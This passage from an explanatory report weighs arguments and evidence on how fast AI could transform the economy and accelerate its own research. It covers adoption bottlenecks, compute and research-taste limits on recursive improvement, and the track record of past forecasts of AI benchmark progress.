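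Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, makes a similar point about cost in remarks reported in MIT FutureTech's *Real reasons AI gains are slow* (2026). He compares adopting AI to installing broadband, which is easy to bring within a mile of a house but very expensive to bring inside. In this comparison, building a powerful model is the easy part, and fitting it into a company's daily operations is the last mile.

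Participants' forecasts of AI use show how strongly they believed adoption would be slow. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median economist in the later study expected 10%, or 24% if AI progress was rapid. For 2050, assuming rapid progress, economists expected 62% and superforecasters only 33%. The superforecasters' figure implies that people would still do two thirds of their work without AI 20 years after it became better than any freelance programmer or bookkeeper. The measure excludes work that AI does entirely on its own, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that firms make little use of AI.

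### Physical and legal limits

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists economists' reasons why firms may be unable to use AI everywhere they want to. These include shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some economists also expected an ageing population, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gains. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

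Laws and public preferences could keep people in jobs that machines can do. One economist expected that even after rapid progress, people in 2050 would still work in politics, medicine and parts of teaching, because society would choose to keep them there. This would support the weakest-task argument even if AI could do every task, since a task that the law reserves for people limits output as much as one that machines can't do.

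### The case for explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth often accept the formula but think AI will eventually remove the bottleneck. If AI and robots can do every task, no task has to stay at a fixed level.

In today's economy, companies can build more machines but not more workers. A factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because there aren't enough people to run them. If robots can replace the workers, the factory can double its workforce too, by building more robots.

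Growth then depends on how quickly robots can build copies of themselves. Suppose that technology never improves, and that a group of robots, with its factories and power stations, can build a copy of all this in one year. If the robots do nothing else, the robot economy doubles every year and is about a thousand times as large after ten years. If half of its output goes to consumers instead, it still grows by 50% a year. But if making a copy takes ten years of work, it grows by at most about 10% a year, even if people consume nothing.

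If AI also did research, each generation of robots could be cheaper or faster to build than the last. In a 2023 review of growth models, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek describe how automating both production and research could make growth accelerate. In a later model by Korinek, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year after AGI, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

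Some supporters of this argument are cautious about its conclusion. In a 2024 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, even assuming that somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought that regulation, physical limits or a failure to make AI do what people want could prevent it.

The reply to the evidence about adoption is that AI could do the work of adoption itself. Electrifying factories took decades partly because few engineers and managers knew how to redesign them, and the rest had to learn. An AI that can do any office job could study a company's records, rewrite its software and train its staff, and thousands of copies could do this in different companies at once. New firms run mostly by AI could also take customers from slower ones, much as online shops did, so adoption wouldn't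 have to wait for existing firms to reorganise.

This reply is strongest for office work, which needs little new equipment. It is much weaker where the delay comes from construction, safety trials or laws that require human approval. An AI manager can fill in a planning application in seconds, but still has to wait for the council to approve it.

### The premises in dispute

The rapid scenario already includes the cheap AI and capable robots that the argument for explosive growth depends on. An economist who takes the scenario literally can't justify a forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s by saying that AI is bad at most jobs.

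But the scenario doesn't specify how many robots there are or how much they cost to build. An economist can accept every ability in it and still forecast 3.5% growth by assuming that robots stay scarce, that firms take decades to reorganise, or that governments reserve a large share of work for people. Explosive growth requires machines to replace people in nearly all tasks, and governments to allow it. The machines must also be able to build more machines quickly, including the mines and chip factories needed to make them.

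History supports a forecast of slow adoption, but every past technology needed people to install it and work alongside it, so that history doesn't show how fast firms would adopt a technology that did this work itself. The robot argument has no precedent, and its result depends heavily on how long robots would take to copy themselves, which nobody has measured.

These limits don't have to slow a takeoff in AI's abilities, since a shortage of nurses or a slow planning office doesn't stop an AI company from improving its software. Such a takeoff would slow only if AI research had bottlenecks too.

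## Why researchers doubt a rapid feedback loop

Most AI researchers who doubt a fast takeoff accept that AI can help build better AI, but they doubt that the improvements would compound quickly. They usually point to a constraint that would slow research however many researchers a company had. Researchers described these constraints in three sets of interviews.

### The interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other technology firms and non-profits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

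Not all of those 16 people are sceptics. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) explains that the count includes anyone who voiced such a doubt at some point in the interview. One question also invited doubts by asking whether participants were sceptical of parts of the idea. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion strictly, as a process that eventually sustains itself without any human involvement. Someone could doubt that this will happen and still expect AI research to become ten times as fast.

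Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They found seven through papers on related subjects, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, which favours people who already think about the question. Field alone decided which themes appeared in each transcript, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. For questions on which each person took a single position, such as whether the path to automated research is clear, the AI model Claude sorted the answers. The counts therefore show only roughly which reasons are common among such people, and they are poor evidence of how common those reasons are in the whole field.

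Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they spend their time and how much of their work AI would take over within five years. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by Jared Leibowich and two colleagues, is about what would happen after AI had automated all the research. It draws on interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies.

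### Computing power for experiments

Eleven of Field and colleagues' 25 participants mentioned computing power as a limit, though some thought companies could solve the problem by building more of it. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which ties up chips. A million AI researchers would still have to queue for the same chips, and one of Forethought's interviewees said that experiments were already backlogged.

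Leibowich and colleagues asked their five participants to imagine an AI company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its supply of chips for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. The participants then estimated how long the company would take to make a given amount of progress.

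| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed after automation | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 times |

These speed-ups would be very large, but they are small next to a 900-fold increase in labour. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace of progress rises with labour to the power λ. With their λ of 1.40, 900 times as much labour would make progress about 14,000 times as fast, and even a λ of 1 would make it 900 times as fast. Speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to a λ of about 0.1 and 0.44. They are lower partly because some AI progress comes from adding chips, which the scenario did not accelerate, but the participants attributed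 the difference mainly to experiments, which the equation leaves out. If λ were that low, r would be well below 1 unless ideas got harder to find much more slowly than past data suggest. With r below 1, AI progress would jump to a faster pace when automation arrived and then slow down.

The participants disagreed about whether the speed-up would fade. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months, but the next seven years' worth to take about three years. Researcher 1 expected a modest speed-up that kept growing. All five came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. So even people who are not especially sceptical about AI take this bottleneck seriously.

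Whether scarce chips would stop a feedback loop depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and the supply of chips limits how fast research can go.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies shifted so much of their spending towards computing that it must have been easy to use in place of people. This gave a σ of 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

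However, AI models were growing at the same time. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of each calculation fell. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as people do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they estimated σ at about zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

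Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing most companies used for research, so the estimate of zero relies on an especially doubtful assumption that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.6 assumes that only the raw amount of computing matters, but if that were true, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the estimate to zero.

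The truth could also lie in between. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a mild bottleneck, using the same formula that economists use for total output, with ρ set to −0.2 (equivalent to a σ of 0.83). If labour and experiments matter equally and labour becomes unlimited, the pace of research rises to:

(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^5 = 32 times its original level

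With 900 times as much labour rather than an unlimited amount, the same formula gives a pace about ten times as fast, in the middle of the range the five researchers gave. A chip shortage therefore has to be fairly severe to prevent a tenfold acceleration. The ceiling drops below ten only if ρ is below about −0.3.

Eth and Davidson reply, in their report for Forethought, that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed to run experiments. This argument works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow along with the leading models. Chan and colleagues point out that a better algorithm makes training and experiments more efficient in the same proportion. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run no more large experiments than before.

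AI might instead learn more from small experiments. If researchers could predict how a method would perform at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. Some predictions of this kind already work. But one of the company researchers interviewed in 2024 warned that some techniques fail in small models and succeed in large ones. For example, training on human feedback works for GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2. How much AI can improve these predictions is probably the most important open question about computing power, and nobody has published the data to answer it.

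### Having ideas and carrying them out

Fifteen of Field and colleagues' participants distinguished choosing research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. According to Field, the most common reason for doubting that recursive improvement is near was the belief that AI first needs a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or taste.

A PhD student said research taste might be hard for AI to learn. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and the valuable ideas are exceptions. Two participants thought AI would find it easy to come up with ideas but hard to reject the bad ones. An AI can practise coding and check its own work because a program either runs or fails, but it has no comparable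 way to check which hypotheses will turn out to matter.

The eight researchers in Owen's interviews described ideas and planning as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as the slow part. They agreed that automation over the next five years would come mainly in engineering. The remaining work would then limit the speed of research, as the weakest tasks do in the economy. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly, research would only double in speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it means AI could write all the code at an AI company without making progress explosive.

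Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general version, in which human researchers move to whatever tasks AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and running it costs nothing, the most research that the company can produce, as a multiple of what its people could do alone, is:

maximum research = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. If extra work can't compensate at all, σ is zero and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, under which research can at most double when AI can do half of the tasks and increase tenfold when it can do 90%. With a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limits are about 6 times and 370 times. So the sceptics' argument holds only if the part of research AI can't do is fairly large, or if extra work on other tasks can't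 make up for it.

The usual reply is that AI will learn to have good ideas in the same way that it learned to code. In Field and colleagues' study, 12 of the 21 participants who stated clear expectations thought that current methods would keep improving until AI matched human AI researchers. One company researcher in the study thought the crucial threshold was whether a model can judge its own answers, because research would then no longer have to wait for people. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes that everything needed to automate the engineering is now in place. He suggests more tentatively that creative ideas may follow if current trends continue.

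Events since 2024 have resolved some of the earlier doubts. Six of Owen's eight participants doubted that AI would soon be able to carry out a well-defined experiment or fix a difficult bug without help. One worried that if an AI agent reported that a method had failed, nobody would know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Chan and colleagues report that staff at the leading companies now give core research tasks to teams of AI agents. These doubts were mainly about engineering, however. Evidence that AI can choose good research directions is newer and more limited.

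Poor judgement also matters more when chips are scarce. A company with plenty of computing power could let AI try thousands of mediocre ideas and keep the few that worked. A company that can run only a few tests needs someone to choose the ideas well beforehand. The two most common doubts in the interviews, about AI's judgement and the supply of chips, therefore reinforce each other, and a breakthrough on either problem would weaken both doubts.

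### Data

Five participants in Field and colleagues' study thought a lack of data could limit AI's ability to improve itself. One, who worked at a leading company, could think of no other limit. Models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

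In mathematics and coding, models now get around this by making their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. AI research should suit this method well, since an AI can change training code and measure whether the resulting model improves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

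The method works less well where it takes a long time to find out in the real world whether an attempt has succeeded. One of Leibowich and colleagues' participants gave robotics and the control of fusion reactors as examples. A shortage of data might therefore hardly slow the feedback loop in AI research, but could delay the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything. Some people at the workshop thought it obvious that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things too, while others expected each new field to need its own expensive data. If the second group is right, takeoff could be fast by the standards of an AI company but slow by those of the AI Impacts surveys, which ask about AI that outperforms people in every profession.

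### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten that time. The company can't use the new model until training finishes. Some experiments also have to happen in order, because each result determines what to try next. Field and colleagues did not count this as a separate reason, but it is a version of Ord's argument about generation time. It is also one reason the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts toward a slower takeoff.

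Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the problem. Companies can keep improving an existing model with further training instead of starting again, and more efficient algorithms can bring a model to a given level sooner. If an algorithm doubles the efficiency of training, a model that would have taken three months to train can be ready in about six weeks. But to get a more capable model from the same chips, the company has to use some or all of the time saved for more training.

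Nobody has direct evidence of how much training time would slow an automated research programme, but training time is probably a weaker objection than the shortage of chips. Even with a three-month delay between improvements, Chan and colleagues' numbers imply that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in a little over two years, far faster than most surveyed researchers expect.

### Ideas that get harder to find

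Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI researchers have also used up some of their easiest gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, each of which can be discovered only once. One of the company researchers interviewed in 2024 expected automated research to face the same problem once it had used up the easy improvements, unless the supply of chips also grew.

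*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds a reason specific to AI. The leading companies already try harder to automate AI research than any other kind of work, so it would be odd if they had left easy ways to speed it up untried.

But no past field had a workforce that grew as fast as an automated one could. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's rate would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

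Whether such a workforce would outpace diminishing returns depends on r, and most central estimates of r are above 1. The researchers who made the newest estimates are cautious about them. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

Tadepalli's newer analysis replaces r with two numbers, because AI can improve in two ways that help research differently. It can become able to do more research tasks, or it can need less computing power to run, so the same chips support more copies. If AI only becomes more efficient, more copies do the tasks it can already do, while people still limit progress on the rest. If it only becomes more capable, the company spreads the same number of copies over more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both kinds of improvement to be above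 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return from being able to do more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Return from being cheaper to run | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Similarly, the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave the feedback-loop argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct. The simulations leave out computing for experiments and training, so a sceptic could reasonably give lower odds.

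If Tadepalli is right, the most common doubt in Field and colleagues' interviews is about the wrong bottleneck. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return from AI being able to do more tasks is well above 1, and the return from cheaper AI is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. But Tadepalli measured AI's growing range of tasks from METR's time horizons, which are based on software and research tasks that people have already completed and timed. Someone who thinks original ideas differ in kind from such tasks would not expect AI's ability to produce them to follow the same trend.

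The weaker return is also less well measured. Published estimates of how fast AI's efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Automation as a gradual process

Some researchers object to the idea that recursive improvement will have a distinct starting point. A scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people talk as if it were "not happening today, but one day somebody will try it". The scientist thought it was already happening gradually, as AI added to the supply of research labour. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI tools as an ordinary step in the history of software, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects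 AI to become reliable at many tasks that it now rarely manages. This would be very useful, but he thinks software development would still face largely the same constraints.

Earlier technologies give this view some support. Engineers have long used computer chips to design better ones, and no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues respond that AI could do a much larger share of the work of improving AI than chips have done in chip design.

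Gradual automation also doesn't have to produce gradual acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, research doubles in speed as AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing half of them, but becomes ten times faster as AI goes from 90% to 99%. AI could therefore take over an impressive amount of work without speeding up progress very much, and it would be wrong to assume from this that automating the remaining tasks would have a similar effect.

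But the share may never reach 99%. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie model, researchers hand some tasks to AI but keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Progress could be very fast in this model, but people would remain central to it.

New evidence may not settle the matter, because both sides can explain it. Some people attribute AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard to a lack of general intelligence, while others blame poor software tools that they expect somebody to fix soon. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who see this as the start of an acceleration will disagree with those who suspect that AI has only taken the easy ones so far. Toner and colleagues found that people at the workshop often failed to address each other's arguments for this reason.

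### Hype and the years since ChatGPT

Experts on the LEAP panel had to explain in writing why they thought rapid AI progress by 2030 was likely or unlikely. In the rationales that Murphy and colleagues quote, the doubters cite AI's track record more than any particular bottleneck. One called Anthropic's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud". Another recalled how long Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars.

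Panelists also drew opposite conclusions from the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release. One thought nothing in that period justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

These are mostly arguments about timelines rather than takeoff. One panelist expected radical change to take longer than four or five years, except after "strong" AGI, which they did not expect by 2030. Company heads' broken promises are a good reason to discount their next promise, but weak evidence about how AI research would go if AI could do all of it.

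### Why companies and universities disagree

In Field and colleagues' study, most company researchers saw a clear path from today's AI to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and the scientist who expected gradual change worked at a leading company.

Company researchers said they disagreed with academics because of what they had seen at work. One said that people inside the companies had watched a series of arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false". Academics have less access to the newest models and to the computing power needed to test them at scale. If this is the main explanation, company researchers' forecasts deserve extra weight.

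Participants also pointed out that people who already believe in very powerful AI are more likely to join these companies. If so, the agreement inside them partly reflects who works there and isn't independent evidence. More sceptical participants added that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody could attract investment by exaggerating in them, though people can come to believe what their employer repeatedly tells the public. Field reports that by August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The statement also asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace, which suggests that impressing investors was not its only aim.

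After decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, academics tend to treat criticism as a sign of competence. One participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought it could cost a researcher funding. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the question at all, which fits the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where few respondents had. Some academics may therefore be sceptical out of habit, without having examined the question. A professor in China described similar disbelief there and attributed it to companies that mainly want to make money from practical applications.

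Former company employees offer a rough check on these explanations, since they have worked inside the companies but no longer depend on them. If first-hand experience were enough to convince people, former employees should share the views of current ones. The four in Field and colleagues' study had mixed views. This is weak evidence against the idea that insiders know something decisive, because four people is a very small sample and employees with doubts may have been the most likely to leave.

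## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Researchers at AI companies say they have repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out to be false. Old forecasts can be used to check that impression because forecasters gave numbers before anyone knew the outcomes. Most of these forecasts are about how well AI would do on a particular test by a particular date, and since 2021 AI has usually done better than forecasters expected. Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have a more mixed record, and no forecast of takeoff itself has a known outcome.

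### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest with cash prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
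| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Contestants had expected AI to take four years, until 2025, to reach about 50% on MATH, but it took one. Their forecasts for MMLU were also too low, though by much less. Their forecasts for the two image benchmarks were close, and slightly too high for the one with altered pictures.

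Nearly all of the forecasting error on the MATH benchmark came from one model, Minerva, which Google announced in the last days of June. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the contestants' forecasts would have looked much more accurate.

People also learned from the surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast MATH and MMLU scores a year ahead. In 2023, he found that his forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were well calibrated. AI experts in a large 2022 tournament did somewhat worse, and superforecasters in the same tournament did worse still.

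### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on topics ranging from AI benchmarks to nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Four of those 38 tested what AI could do, and both the superforecasters and the specialists had thought the actual results unlikely.

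| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply that the chance of all four happening was:

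0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about one in 32,000. The experts' figures would imply one in 500.

But language models got better at reasoning in general, and this raised all four scores. At the extreme, the Olympiad result would happen only if AI had improved enough for the other three to happen too. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the Olympiad result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The right figure is somewhere between that and the one you get by treating the four results as independent. When something happens that a forecaster gave an 8.6% chance, it is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, so the tournament is much better evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI than that experts did. Steinhardt's first contest adds less evidence than it seems to, since two of its four benchmarks were also in the tournament.

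### LEAP's forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in 2025, when everyone on the panel could know about these surprises. Even so, outcomes have already exceeded the panel's median forecasts on a few questions.

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026. GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, though a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

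However, a reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the current set contained only 15 problems, so the 14% forecast meant solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked its question, four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. An increase from three problems to five is much less dramatic than reaching the 2030 forecast within weeks.

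METR measures its 80% time horizon on a larger set of tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected this horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

Later measurements suggest that 3.4 hours was far too low. In METR's November results, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it passed 3.4 hours before the end of May and eight hours in early October.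 The median expert had expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. These dates in May and October are extrapolated, though, and the latest 80% measurement on the tasks the panel was forecasting is from May.

Time horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times hardly depend on how one treats uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. But a consistent error in those human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. This would not explain why the panelists' forecasts were wrong, because the same error would affect the 1.5 hours they started from.

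A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Horizons kept doubling at least as fast after they passed half an hour, so AI's underlying ability may have been improving faster than the trend in horizons suggests.

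### The Riemann hypothesis

LEAP also asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In forecasts from August and September 2025, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

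The panel's near-term forecasts were almost exactly what the historical record would give. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions kept arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more in the 5.3 years between the survey and the end of 2030 would be:

1 − e^(−5.3/25) ≈ 0.19

For the end of 2027, the same calculation gives 9%. The median expert's answers therefore match those of someone who assumed that AI would contribute to every solution but wouldn't make solutions more frequent. Few panelists probably reasoned this way, although many of the sceptical ones cited the record of one solution in 25 years.

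Sceptics also argued that these problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, which current kinds of AI could not produce. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the view that this difference would stop AI from solving such problems for long.

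Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules, not because of doubts about AI's ability. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panelists thought this almost ruled out 2027 and 2030. If the question depends on an award, the earliest possible date is late 2028, so the 10% forecast for 2027 would score well even though the proof came in time.

A quarter of the experts on the panel gave the event at least even odds of happening by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. When a single event happens after a 20% forecast, that is weak evidence against the forecasters, but here it is good evidence for the first group over the second.

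LEAP's three early results probably make its panelists look worse than they are, because a forecast for 2030 can't be proved too high before then. The same panelists expected that in 2030 AI-discovered drugs would account for 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, and either forecast could still prove too high.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

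The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, avoided this problem by running a survey with a fixed deadline. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. By that date, all but one of the questions had an answer. The 421 forecasters came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI analysed the results.

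| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
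| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low. As a group, these forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the largest miss, on Cybench, partly to people who did not extrapolate the existing trend and partly to people who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

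While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. This made the FrontierMath question much easier for people who answered afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, had answered a week before the announcement. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark, with FrontierMath the exception.

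Revenue was the biggest surprise. It grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. The survey's baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but even tripling the corrected end-of-year figure, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was also too low.

The forecasters underestimated AI revenue. This complicates the common view that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in the real world, since revenue depends on what customers will pay for. They also overestimated public concern, with some expecting job losses and worries about safety to make AI a major political issue within the year.

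People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. One reason may be that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how far high scores reflect progress toward HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about this question.

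### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra made a new set of forecasts. METR's longest 50% time horizon was then just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 because progress seemed to have sped up recently.

Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. She now guessed that AI agents would reach a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. She also thought that horizons might then start to grow much faster, because most projects of that length consist of shorter tasks that a team of agents could divide up.

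METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, so the original forecast now looks better than the revised one. The comparison is rough, because METR had switched to harder tasks and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons. But the February estimate was a weak reason for such a large revision, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Another of Cotra's forecasts continued a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, which stood at 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast 169 for the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Two newer models have since taken the top places.

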